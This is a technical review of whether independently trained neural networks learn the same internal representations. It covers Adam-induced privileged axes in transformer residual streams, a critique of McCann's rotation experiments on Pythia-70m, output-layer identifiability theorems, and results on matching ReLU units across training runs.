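A few coordinates of the stream behave very differently from the rest, although by this argument individual coordinates should mean nothing. Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried to explain why these large values line up with the axes. In a d-dimensional stream, a large feature that pointed in a random direction would add only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate. But in a model with 200 million parameters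 and a 1,280-dimensional stream, they found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch.

Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for heavy-tailed distributions. The coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a Gaussian, so if the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis near 3. The measured values were far higher. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

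To find the cause of the heavy tails, they replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, but the tails remained. Rounding errors also seemed an unlikely cause, because rotating all the weight matrices of the trained model barely changed its loss. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of 3, and the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers worked in. Using a different rotation at each place where a layer reads from or writes to the stream almost eliminated the tails. Both models reached the same loss as the original. The preferred axes are therefore a side effect of training that the model does not need, and they depend on many layers using the same coordinates.

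That left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), gradient descent moves them in the direction (−3, −1), while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, in the direction (−1, −1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam steps along (−1, 1). In the original axes, that step is (−1.41, 0), so the second weight does not change. Gradient descent still moves along (−3, −1) in the original axes.

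Elhage and colleagues called their verdict provisional because they had not trained a model without Adam. Caples and Neuhaus ran that test in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a model with 12 million parameters trained on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, it stayed near 0, though training needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They tested only one small model, but the optimiser was the only thing they changed. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing models into low-precision numbers, cites further work in which making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers.

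*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's update commutes with reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, but not with a general rotation. Singh trained two transformers that started out as the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys in each attention head, which does not change the loss. Under gradient descent they remained the same function, apart from rounding errors. Under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their W_QᵀW_K products had a relative difference of 56 per cent, so the starting rotation had affected what the model learned.

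So Adam reduces the symmetry of training from all rotations to signed permutations. Coordinates still need not match across runs, because Adam applies the same update rule to each one. One run may put its largest outlier in coordinate 17 and another in coordinate 803. Only a minority of coordinates contain outliers, and Adam might leave the rest of the stream about as arbitrary as gradient descent would.

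The finding that models can do without preferred axes is compatible with evidence that Adam performs worse when a model's parameters are rotated, because the experiments rotated different things. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the activations that pass between layers and left each weight matrix in its own coordinates. Rotating the parameters mixes weights that belong to different units or even different layers. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained much worse with Adam under such a rotation. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), the damage grew as the rotation mixed weights from a wider part of the network.

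The preferred axes may also disappear as developers adopt newer optimisers. Singh classes Muon, one such optimiser, among those whose updates do not depend on how the axes are rotated. But Gong and colleagues note that developers who use a newer optimiser commonly keep Adam-style updates for the embedding and output matrices. Those matrices connect directly to the residual stream, so updating them this way could still introduce preferred axes.

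### McCann's comparison of nine language models

If the loss does not determine the rotation of the residual stream, independently trained models should have differently rotated streams. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that such models compute the same function and differ almost only by a uniformly random rotation, which maps one model's stream onto another's.

McCann used two kinds of model, Pythia-70m and a toy model. Pythia-70m is a six-layer language model with 71 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. EleutherAI has released nine independently trained runs of it. The toy model has two layers, 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It takes strings of three kinds of brackets and outputs the type of each bracket, the current nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. Five runs of the toy model shared frozen input and output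 weights, and another five shared no weights.

In the main experiment, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run's residual stream and applied it to another's. McCann scored the result by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean activation, and negative for anything worse. On Pythia, the score was negative in most internal layers. McCann then fitted a rotation R between the two runs by Procrustes alignment on one batch of activations, rotated the second run's activations, and applied the same autoencoder again.

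| | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | negative | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance ‖R − I‖ | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected of a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

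The bottom row follows from ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R, because the trace of a random rotation is close to 0. In the runs with shared weights, R should leave some directions unchanged. If R fixes k directions and is random on the rest, the distance is about √(2(64 − k)). The measured range therefore corresponds to 7 to 20 fixed directions, which is plausible for such a small set of inputs and outputs.

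McCann is an independent researcher working alone, and the larger model is tiny by current standards. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post presenting the work, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim of uniform randomness most closely. Several of the paper's conclusions go beyond what its measurements support.

### Decoder cosines that should not be so high

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each run and matched the decoder columns by cosine similarity, without rotation. On Pythia the mean best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and at intermediate layers at least 99 per cent of the features had a match above 0.5. McCann concludes that decoders agree across runs but encoders do not.

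A cosine of 0.9 between unaligned decoder columns from different runs can't be right if the rotation between the runs is random. Each column is a direction in its own run's activation space, so the rotation also rotates the columns, and they should match no better than random directions. With eight features per dimension, the dictionary has 4,096 columns, and the best match for a random direction among that many has a cosine of about 0.16. With 16,384 columns, it would be only about 0.18. Autoencoders with different starting weights often disagree even on a single fixed network, which makes 0.9 across networks even more surprising.

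A shared initialisation would explain the high cosines, but the paper does not state how McCann initialised the autoencoders. If they all began with the same random decoder, and training moved most columns only a little, the columns would match regardless of what the language models had learned. Small movements are plausible because the Pythia autoencoders had 256 sequences of 256 tokens for both training and evaluation, or about 16 tokens per feature. Confirming this requires the code or a rerun with a different seed for each autoencoder. Until then, the high cosines are not evidence of shared features. They also do not support McCann's criticism of earlier studies, which reported similar values and may have obtained them in some other way.

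### How much the rotation explains

McCann fed the toy model's autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it still reconstructed 94 to 98 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder of this kind can reconstruct almost any data with the right covariance. Explained-variance scores of 0.85 to 0.99 after alignment therefore show that the rotation lines up the high-variance directions, but not that the same features are active on the same inputs.

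McCann tested that separately by running one autoencoder on both models and correlating each feature's activations across the text. The rotation raised the mean correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 on Pythia, and from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74 on the toy model. The rotation finds a real correspondence, since matching covariances alone would have left these correlations near zero. But at a correlation of 0.44, one run's feature accounts for only 19 per cent of its counterpart's variance. The remainder, which McCann calls small, is most of the signal for individual features on Pythia.

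McCann searched over the toy network's known symmetries (head order, rotations inside heads, neuron order and scale, and rotation of the stream) and found no alignment that brought the weights of two runs close together. When one run was used to predict how much removing a component would change the loss in the other, the predictions correlated with the actual changes at only 0.52 to 0.69. The search may have missed a better alignment, but on this evidence the runs are not rotated copies of one another.

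### Whether the rotation is random

A random rotation between two independent runs would not be surprising. If the starting weights are Gaussian, a rotated start is as likely as the original, and if training uses gradient descent, a rotated start leads to a rotated result. Under these two assumptions, the rotation between runs is uniformly random by symmetry alone. Pythia's developers used Adam, which breaks this symmetry by scaling each coordinate's update separately, so the interesting possibility is that some coordinates match one to one.

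McCann compared the eigenvalues of each R with those of uniformly random rotations, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was 1.000, both for all eigenvalues together and for each rotation separately. A p-value this high is suspicious because the test assumes independent draws. The eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other and spread very evenly around the unit circle, so the test is bound to pass for matrices of this kind. Comparing 512 independent values with 5,120 would typically give a gap of about 0.04, but McCann measured gaps of 0.007 to 0.010.

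Passing the distance and eigenvalue tests also proves little. A cyclic shift, which moves every coordinate one place along, is highly ordered but would pass both. In 512 dimensions, its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced.

McCann checked for permutations and found that the nearest one was 29.6 away from R, with a spread of 0.03. A random matrix gives about the same distance. But one shared outlier coordinate would lower the distance by only about 0.03, so a few could go unnoticed. A permutation without sign flips would also miss any outlier that changed sign between runs. The result excludes widespread agreement between coordinates, but not the handful of shared axes that Adam might produce.

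### One rotation or a different one for each layer

The architecture's exact symmetry allows only a single rotation shared by every layer of the residual stream. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each layer, so good scores at every layer do not show that the runs differ by one shared rotation.

Oskin took two models trained from different seeds, aligned them by their unembeddings, and compared the directions that represent concepts in each layer. The unembeddings agreed well (R² = 0.81). If one rotation related the two residual streams, the same alignment would have matched the middle layers. Instead, the concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random orientations and about 20 degrees of measurement noise within a single model. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and four of the nine baseline runs in the study failed to train properly,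 so the result needs repeating.

Oskin says the task does not determine the orientation of the middle layers. Other runs support this, since models reached about the same quality with any of 13 fixed rotations inserted halfway through the network. This freedom in orientation is better described as a family of different solutions that work equally well. It is not an exact symmetry of a given network, because the residual stream carries the contents of the middle layers forward to the unembedding.

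McCann's remaining experiments provide less evidence. Steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, had a larger effect on other Pythia runs than on the run they came from. McCann interprets this as an inverted effect, but McCann measured the size of the change in the output distribution, which can't show whether the effect was reversed. The post lists better steering after rotation as a prediction, not as a result.

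McCann also compared an early and a late checkpoint of a single Pythia run. Reconstruction failed there too, with an explained variance of −0.86, although ‖R − I‖ was only 16.81. By the trace formula, the average diagonal entry of that R is 0.72. The axes had therefore rotated only partially, which shows that transfer can fail without a random rotation.

### What the output layer determines

Training constrains the residual stream most directly at its end. Let h(x) be the final d-dimensional vector for a context x, and u_a the unembedding vector of token a, so that the token's logit is u_aᵀh(x). For n contexts and V tokens, the logits form an n × V matrix that is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × V matrix. Its rank is therefore at most d, however large the vocabulary. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. The log-probabilities equal the logits minus one number for each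 context, so their matrix has rank at most d + 1.

For example, if d = 1 and three tokens have the vectors 1, 0 and −1, their logits are h, 0 and −h. The middle token can never be the single most likely one, though all three are equally likely when h = 0. A language model with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens is much less restricted, but it still can't produce every possible table of next-token probabilities.

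The same limit makes the final representation identifiable. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), Roeder, Metz and Kingma prove that two models with equal output distributions have final representations that differ by at most an invertible linear map. The theorem covers any model whose probabilities are a softmax of inner products, and they list GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT as examples.

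Suppose models h and h′ assign the same probabilities in every context. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens a and b is then the same in both. The softmax total cancels from the ratio, and taking the logarithm gives

(u′_a − u′_b)ᵀ h′(x) = (u_a − u_b)ᵀ h(x).

Now choose d pairs of tokens and put their difference vectors into the columns of two d × d matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations become L′ᵀh′(x) = Lᵀh(x). If both matrices are invertible,

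h′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ h(x) = A h(x).

The same pairs work for every context x, so A does not depend on x. The layers before h can be arbitrarily nonlinear because the argument does not depend on them. The token vectors undergo the inverse transformation, up to a shared shift that the softmax cancels.

Roeder and colleagues require L and L′ to be invertible and call this the diversity condition. It needs at least d + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in d independent directions. A language model easily has enough tokens, but a ten-class image classifier with 64 final units has too few classes. Its ten class vectors have at most nine independent differences, so the other 55 directions can vary without affecting the output. This may be why Kornblith and colleagues found that two such networks shared only about ten dimensions of their 64-unit final pooling layer.

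RMSNorm strengthens the conclusion by restricting the linear map A to a rotation or reflection. Folding the final gains into the unembedding makes h(x) the normalised vector itself. Its length is then √d in every context and in both models, so A must preserve the length of every h(x), and h(x)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)h(x) = 0 for all contexts. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or about 131,000 for d = 512, and the same number of contexts in general position is enough to force AᵀA = I.

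The argument extends to models of different widths. Suppose the second model is wider but has the same output distribution, and the first still satisfies the diversity condition. Stacking enough token differences gives D′h′(x) = D h(x), where D has independent columns. Solving for h(x) shows that the narrower representation is a linear function of the wider one. The equations determine only the part of h′(x) that D′ does not send to zero, which is a linear function of h(x), and leave the rest unconstrained. The extra width must go partly unused because both models produce the same matrix of logit differences, and its rank can't exceed the smaller width.

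Roeder and colleagues also trained two small language models with two-dimensional representations on the same text. The two sets of representations looked different, but a linear map aligned them closely. In larger experiments, agreement improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Nearly equal distributions

The theorem requires exactly equal distributions, which real runs never have, and nearly equal distributions do not guarantee that its conclusion nearly holds. For example, two models could each have five tokens and a two-dimensional final layer. In model A, the vectors for tokens 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie in that order at the corners of a regular pentagon. Model B uses the same corners but puts token k at corner 2k (mod 5), so tokens that are adjacent in model A are not adjacent in model B. Each of five contexts has a different correct next token, and each model represents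 the context by a vector of length c that points at that token's corner.

With token vectors of length 1 and c = 20, both models give the right token a probability of 99.9998 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about 0.00004 nats between their outputs and shrinks towards zero as c grows. Both models also satisfy the diversity condition, yet the best linear map from A's representations to B's has an R² of exactly 0, and their linear CKA is also exactly 0.

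The proof uses the log-probabilities of all tokens equally, including the wrong ones. In the pentagon, the two models' log-probabilities for some wrong tokens differ by about 22 nats, but the divergence weights each difference by a probability of about one in a million. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee similar representations, but close log-probabilities on enough tokens would, provided that L′ is far from singular.

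Language is less extreme than this example. The model that Elhage and colleagues rotated had a test loss of 3.02 nats, so it usually spread probability over a number of tokens, and differences between likely tokens affect the divergence. But in any context, most of the vocabulary has negligible probability, and training does little to make two runs agree about those tokens.

In Han's experiments on damaged Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, restoring the internal geometry did not restore the outputs, nor did restoring the outputs repair the geometry. When Han restored the internal representations to a CKA of about 0.99 with the original, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) remained 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's. Training the damaged model to match the original's output distribution instead brought the perplexity to within about 1 per cent of the original's, and the two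 models agreed on the most likely token 98 per cent of the time, but their internal representations were no better aligned than before. The linear theorem covers only the last of these representations. Earlier representations affect the output through nonlinear blocks, so identifying them even approximately requires further assumptions about those blocks.

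## How elementwise nonlinearities remove rotational freedom

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, so it can be rotated without changing what the network computes, as long as the surrounding weights are rotated to match. A feed-forward block applies one, the activation function, to its hidden units, so rotating those units usually changes what the network computes even with matching changes to the weights.

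A layer with two ReLU units is enough to show why. Let z₁ and z₂ be the preactivations, the numbers that enter the ReLU, and suppose that a second network has the same layer but mixes them first:

(z₁, z₂) → ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₁ − z₂)/√2).

This map preserves all lengths and angles, so in a linear network the next weight matrix could undo it. The map sends (−1, 1) to (0, −1.41) and (−1, −1) to (−1.41, 0), and ReLU turns both results into (0, 0). Applied to the original points, ReLU gives (0, 1) and (0, 0). The mixed layer has lost a distinction that the original layer kept, and no later layer can recover it.

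### Which linear maps pass through an activation function

Suppose an invertible matrix A acts on the preactivations, just before an activation function φ. The next layer can compensate if there is an invertible matrix B with

φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z,

because it can then multiply its own weights by B⁻¹. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such A the intertwiner group of φ. If φ is the identity, every invertible A qualifies, with B = A.

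For ReLU, the equation ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) holds for all z only if the invertible matrix A is a permutation with positive rescaling. Let e_j be the vector with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Setting z = −e_j makes the right side zero, so −Ae_j has no positive coordinate, and therefore A has no negative entries. Setting z = e_j then shows that A and B have the same columns, so B = A. Next, let z = e_j − te_k, where k differs from j and t is large. The right side is still column j of A, because ReLU removes the negative coordinate. On the left, coordinate i of Az is negative whenever A_ik > 0, so ReLU sets it to zero and A_ij must be 0. Each row of A therefore has only one nonzero entry and, since A is invertible, so does each column.

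For tanh, substituting z = te_j into tanh(Az) = B tanh(z) gives tanh(A_ij t) = B_ij tanh(t). Small values of t require A_ij = B_ij, and large values require B_ij to be 1, −1 or 0. If a row had two nonzero entries, setting the matching coordinates of z to t or −t, with the same signs as those entries, and the rest to zero would make the left side tanh(2t), which stays below 1, while the right side approached 2. Each row therefore has at most one nonzero entry, which leaves only signed permutations.

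| Activation function | Linear maps that pass through | Free parameters for 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | all invertible maps | 262,144 |
| ReLU | permutations with positive rescaling | 512 |
| tanh | permutations with sign changes | 0 |
| Sigmoid | permutations | 0 |
| GELU | permutations | 0 |

Sigmoid differs from tanh here only because the definition leaves out shifts. Flipping the sign of a sigmoid's input turns s into 1 − s, and the next layer's bias can absorb the 1, so sigmoid networks with biases allow sign changes too. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, is close to z/2 + 0.4z² near zero. Scaling its input by a nonzero a multiplies the first term by a and the second by a², so the whole output scales by one factor only if a = 1.

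A theorem of Godfrey and colleagues, restated in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024), generalizes this pattern. Every allowed map is a permutation times a diagonal matrix if φ is neither constant nor linear, is differentiable except at finitely many points, and gives an invertible matrix when applied to each entry of the identity matrix.

These results require equality for every possible z. If both preactivations are positive on all the data, ReLU acts as the identity on that data, and a suitable bias can keep them positive after a rotation. The nonlinearity distinguishes particular axes only where the data fall on both sides of a unit's threshold.

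Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the restriction matters in practice. They took small image classifiers, transformed the preactivations of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 more passes through the data. Accuracy dropped significantly less after a random permutation with positive rescaling than after a random rotation. They also counted units that responded to a single human-labelled concept, such as an object or a texture. Rotating the activations of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reduced the count. Rotation did not reduce it in a version trained without the ReLU at the end of each residual block, but that version had far fewer such units before rotation.

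So the function a ReLU layer computes depends on its axes, and training seems to make use of them. But both experiments concern the axes of one network at a time. Two training runs could each produce meaningful axes with different features on them.

### Reading the weights off the function

A stronger result is available for many ReLU networks: anyone who knows the function exactly can work out the weights. With one input and one hidden layer, the network computes

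f(x) = Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j x + b_j),

whose graph consists of straight pieces. Unit j bends the graph at x = −b_j/w_j, and the slope changes there by a_j|w_j|. The function therefore reveals each unit's threshold and the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, but not how the product divides between the two.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extended this idea to deep networks. With several inputs, each first-layer unit switches on along a flat boundary, whose equation gives the unit's weights up to a constant factor. The boundary of a deeper unit bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, and the size of the bend gives the weight between them. Rolnick and Körding proved that, for almost all networks that meet two conditions, the boundaries determine the architecture, weights and biases of the hidden layers, up to permutation and rescaling.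 The conditions are that neighbouring regions with different activation patterns have different linear functions, and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross.

Their algorithm needs only to query the network. It searches along random lines for points where the slope of the output changes and fits a flat boundary around each point. It then checks whether the boundary continues without bending, as only a first-layer boundary does. On small networks, some of them trained to classify handwritten digits, it recovered first-layer weights with very small errors but sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

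Some weights cannot be recovered from the function a network computes. Suppose one unit computes h = ReLU(x − 1), and a second unit in the next layer computes ReLU(wh − x). When x ≤ 1, h is zero, so w has no effect. When x > 1, the second unit is off for any w ≤ 1. Every such w therefore gives the same function, ReLU(−x). Rolnick and Körding point out that cases like this fill a region of positive volume in the space of weights, so they are not rare coincidences. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the number of weight directions that affect the function varies across that space.

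In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) consider ReLU architectures whose layers never widen from input to output. For any such architecture, they construct one network for which permutation and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They do not prove that every network has this property, or that trained ones do. For tanh networks with a single hidden layer and one output, Sussmann (1992) proved that the function determines the weights up to permutation and sign changes if no unit is superfluous. Rolnick and Körding credit Fefferman (1994) with a similar result for deep tanh networks.

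### Why runs can still learn different units

All of these theorems assume that two networks compute exactly the same function on all inputs, but training only requires low loss on the data. For example, if one pixel is black in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it can take any values without affecting the outputs on those images. Braun and colleagues describe this freedom for any input direction in which the data have no component.

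The differences can be much larger. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starts produced six kinds of solution in two families. Networks from different families computed different functions, and their tables of inner products between the inputs' representations were nearly uncorrelated.

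For example, two hand-built networks can solve the same problem differently. Network A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and network B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Input | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

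A gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same hidden vector, and B gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same hidden vector. No transformation, even a nonlinear one, turns one representation into the other, so the networks are not equivalent under even the loosest definition. They give the same outputs on all four inputs of the task, but at (0.5, 0.5), which lies between those inputs, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1.

Two networks can give nearly the same output for every input and still have different units. Consider the function x² + y² on the disc of radius 1. Network A approximates x² with straight segments of width 0.01, using one ReLU for each change of slope, does the same for y², and adds the results. Network B does this with the rotated coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, which works equally well because u² + v² = x² + y². Each network has about 400 hidden units, and their outputs never differ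 by more than 0.00005. But each unit in A depends only on x or only on y, while each unit in B depends only on u or only on v. If inputs are spread evenly over the disc, no preactivation in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any in B.

The slope changes in A and B lie in different places, so an observer with unlimited precision could tell the functions apart and recover both sets of weights. Training doesn't have that precision. Weight recovery requires functions to be exactly equal, which is a much stronger premise than near-equality.

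### From linear agreement to matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) assume that the preactivations of two networks agree at two adjacent layers up to an injective affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift that never sends two different vectors to the same one. They prove that every used unit in the earlier layer of one network then matches a distinct unit in the other, up to a nonzero scale.

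A ReLU unit is used if the data cross its threshold, the next layer gives it a nonzero weight, and part of its threshold boundary is not shared with any other unit. The first condition means that the unit is on for some inputs and off for others nearby, and the third excludes duplicates. A unit that is always on contributes only a linear term, and one that is always off contributes nothing, so neither can be identified.

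The proof follows the kinks, the places where a function changes slope:

1. Let the input to the layer cross the threshold z_j = 0 of a used unit in network A. The slope of the next layer's preactivations changes abruptly, by an amount proportional to the unit's outgoing weights. Everything else varies smoothly there.
2. The next layer of network B is an injective affine function of A's. An affine map has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot create or move a kink, and an injective one cannot erase it. B's next layer must have a kink at the same place.
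3. B can only have kinks where one of its own units crosses its threshold. Some unit of B must therefore have the same threshold boundary as unit j in A.
4. Two nonconstant affine functions that are zero on the same flat boundary are multiples of each other. Since B's preactivations are affine functions of A's, the B unit is a multiple of z_j.

For example, the original two-unit layer from the start of this section has kinks along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while the mixed version has them along z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂. The preactivations of the two versions agree up to a linear map, but the next layer's preactivations cannot agree in this way if that layer uses all the units.

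For ReLU, the multiple in step 4 may be negative, because the position of a kink does not tell which side of it the unit is active on. This is more than a technicality. For any numbers that sum to zero, g₁ + g₂ + g₃ = 0, the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t gives

ReLU(g₁) + ReLU(g₂) + ReLU(g₃) = ReLU(−g₁) + ReLU(−g₂) + ReLU(−g₃).

Two networks with three units each can thus compute the same function even though each unit in one is active exactly when its partner in the other is inactive. This requires finely tuned weights, but the networks still match under the theorem's definition. If g₁ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the correlation between ReLU(g₁) and ReLU(−g₁) is −0.47, so matching units by their activations would not pair them.

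Yamins and Nayebi use the theorem to relate the share of matching units to the difficulty of the task. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss. In a network that reaches this loss, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the units in a layer of width d have a match. For a layer of 512 units and a task that needs 400 of them, that would be 78 per cent. Nobody has measured m for a realistic network. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, on the grounds that larger models keep improving and so must be using their extra capacity. They propose estimating it by pruning networks or retraining them at smaller widths.

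### How much error the theorem tolerates

Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. All the units that the task requires match to any chosen accuracy once the errors of the affine maps at both layers are small enough. The bound contains a constant that depends on the set of networks considered, and Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate it for any architecture.

The networks for x² + y² suggest that an extremely small difference in outputs can be enough to leave individual units unmatched. Their hidden-layer preactivations are all affine functions of x and y, so the two layers agree exactly up to an affine map. Their outputs agree to within 0.00005. Nearly every unit is used, yet none has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other network. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires exactly equal outputs. Each unit changes the slope by only 0.02, and many small kinks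 in one direction can replace many small kinks in another. The guarantee is useful when individual units contribute a lot to the next layer, but it may be of very little use for a wide layer that spreads the computation over thousands of units.

One measurement fits the theorem less well than Yamins and Nayebi suggest. Thobani and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers similar to AlexNet from different seeds and found that linear maps between runs worked well before each nonlinearity and much less well after it. If the units matched up to positive scaling, ReLU would preserve the match, and linear maps would work just as well afterwards. The drop therefore suggests that many units do not match in this way, which agrees with direct comparisons of neurons across runs. Yamins and Nayebi instead interpret the drop as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities.

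### Agreement that spreads upstream

Yamins and Nayebi use what they call a zippering theorem to explain why two runs should agree up to an affine map at adjacent layers. The theorem needs agreement only at the last layer compared. In each network, the preactivations of that layer are sums of ReLUs of the preactivations one layer below. After an affine map, the two networks' sums are the same function of the input. If that function determines the terms of its sum, the units below must match, so their preactivations agree up to rescaling and reordering. The same argument then applies one layer further down, and so on towards the input.

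For language models with equal output distributions, the linear theorem of Roeder and colleagues could supply the starting point.

Recovering the individual terms from their sum requires each layer to be minimal. Roughly, this means that no unit is idle, constant, a copy or mirror image of another, or otherwise replaceable by a combination of the rest. Even then, some exceptional networks have two different sets of units that give the same sum, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that these networks occupy zero volume in the space of weights.

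The exceptional networks occupy zero volume, but this doesn't rule them out in practice, because training doesn't pick weights at random and can easily end in a set of zero volume. Weight decay, for example, drives the weights of a useless unit to exactly zero in the limit. The authors see no reason why training should favour the exceptional networks, but they leave open for future work whether it does and whether real networks are minimal. The result is new and the proof is long. The authors developed some key steps with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro and report that they verified the final proofs themselves.

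Errors make the conclusion weaker with every layer. In the approximate version, the share of units in a layer of width d that fail to match to accuracy θ is at most

e² · ΠL² / ((1 − θ)² d),

where e is the error at the last layer and each L limits how much the error can grow in one step towards the input. Suppose the error can double at each of five steps, the layer has 512 units, and θ is 0.9. The bound is then 200e², so guaranteeing a match for even half the units would require e to be 0.05 or less. With a factor of 3 per step instead of 2, e would have to be below about 0.007.

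For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that the argument implies that units match across models inside feed-forward blocks, but that residual streams agree only up to an affine map. This is consistent with the stream's rotational symmetry.

### What spare units allow

Theiss and colleagues study what happens when networks are not minimal. They analyse networks with one hidden layer that has more units than the function needs, and show that a broad class of changes to the weights preserves the function exactly while altering the hidden layer in three ways:

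- Adding features. A new unit can compute anything at all if its outgoing weights are zero, or if a second copy cancels it.
- Duplicating features. Two copies of a unit can replace the original if their outgoing weights sum to the original's.
- Rescaling features. For ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

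These changes can greatly affect measures such as CKA, because each unit adds its own term to the table of inner products, and rescaling or duplicating the unit changes the size of that term. An added unit with a large scale can dominate the table without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues compare such tables with a fixed reference, such as one from brain recordings, and measure similarity by the correlation between their entries. They prove that the range of possible scores for a single function grows with the width of the layer, up to a limit that does not depend on the function.

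If the test inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average or extrapolation of the others, the scores can come arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1. But the width that guarantees this is large. For P test inputs, it is P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units more than the function needs, or 4,949 extra units for 100 images and 499,499 for 1,000.

Theiss and colleagues also prove that if a threshold boundary contributes a kink to the function, every network they can reach by these changes must have at least one unit with that boundary. These networks therefore share a core of necessary units, though some of those units may face the opposite way. The extra units are free to differ, and one-to-one matching would penalise them.

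This is compatible with the Yamins–Nayebi theorems, which exclude idle and duplicate units by assumption. Yamins and Nayebi adopt the division into a core and an arbitrary remainder when they extend their results to CKA. But the two groups disagree about what to expect from real networks. Yamins and Nayebi argue that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, so similar representations are close to inevitable. Theiss and colleagues reply that developers usually build larger models for harder tasks, so the number of spare units need not shrink. The disagreement is about what share of a trained layer is redundant, which neither paper measures.

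Training may also remove the spare features even when there is room for them. Theiss and colleagues consider the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among those related by their three changes. A unit whose incoming weights have length 1 and whose outgoing weights have length 4 adds 1 + 16 = 17 to this sum. Rescaling can change both lengths to 2, which preserves their product and reduces the unit's contribution to 8. Minimizing the sum therefore fixes the scale of every unit. An added feature increases the sum without contributing to the function, so the network with the smallest sum has no added features.

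They prove that under two further conditions, all the smallest networks have the same table of inner products, whatever their width. The necessary units alone must be able to produce any linear part of the function, and their weight patterns must be linearly independent. Each unit then contributes to the table in proportion to its weight in the function. Braun and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear networks, and here too it makes weight decay a plausible reason for runs to agree. But weight decay also changes which function a network learns, and the theorem applies only to networks that compute the same function.

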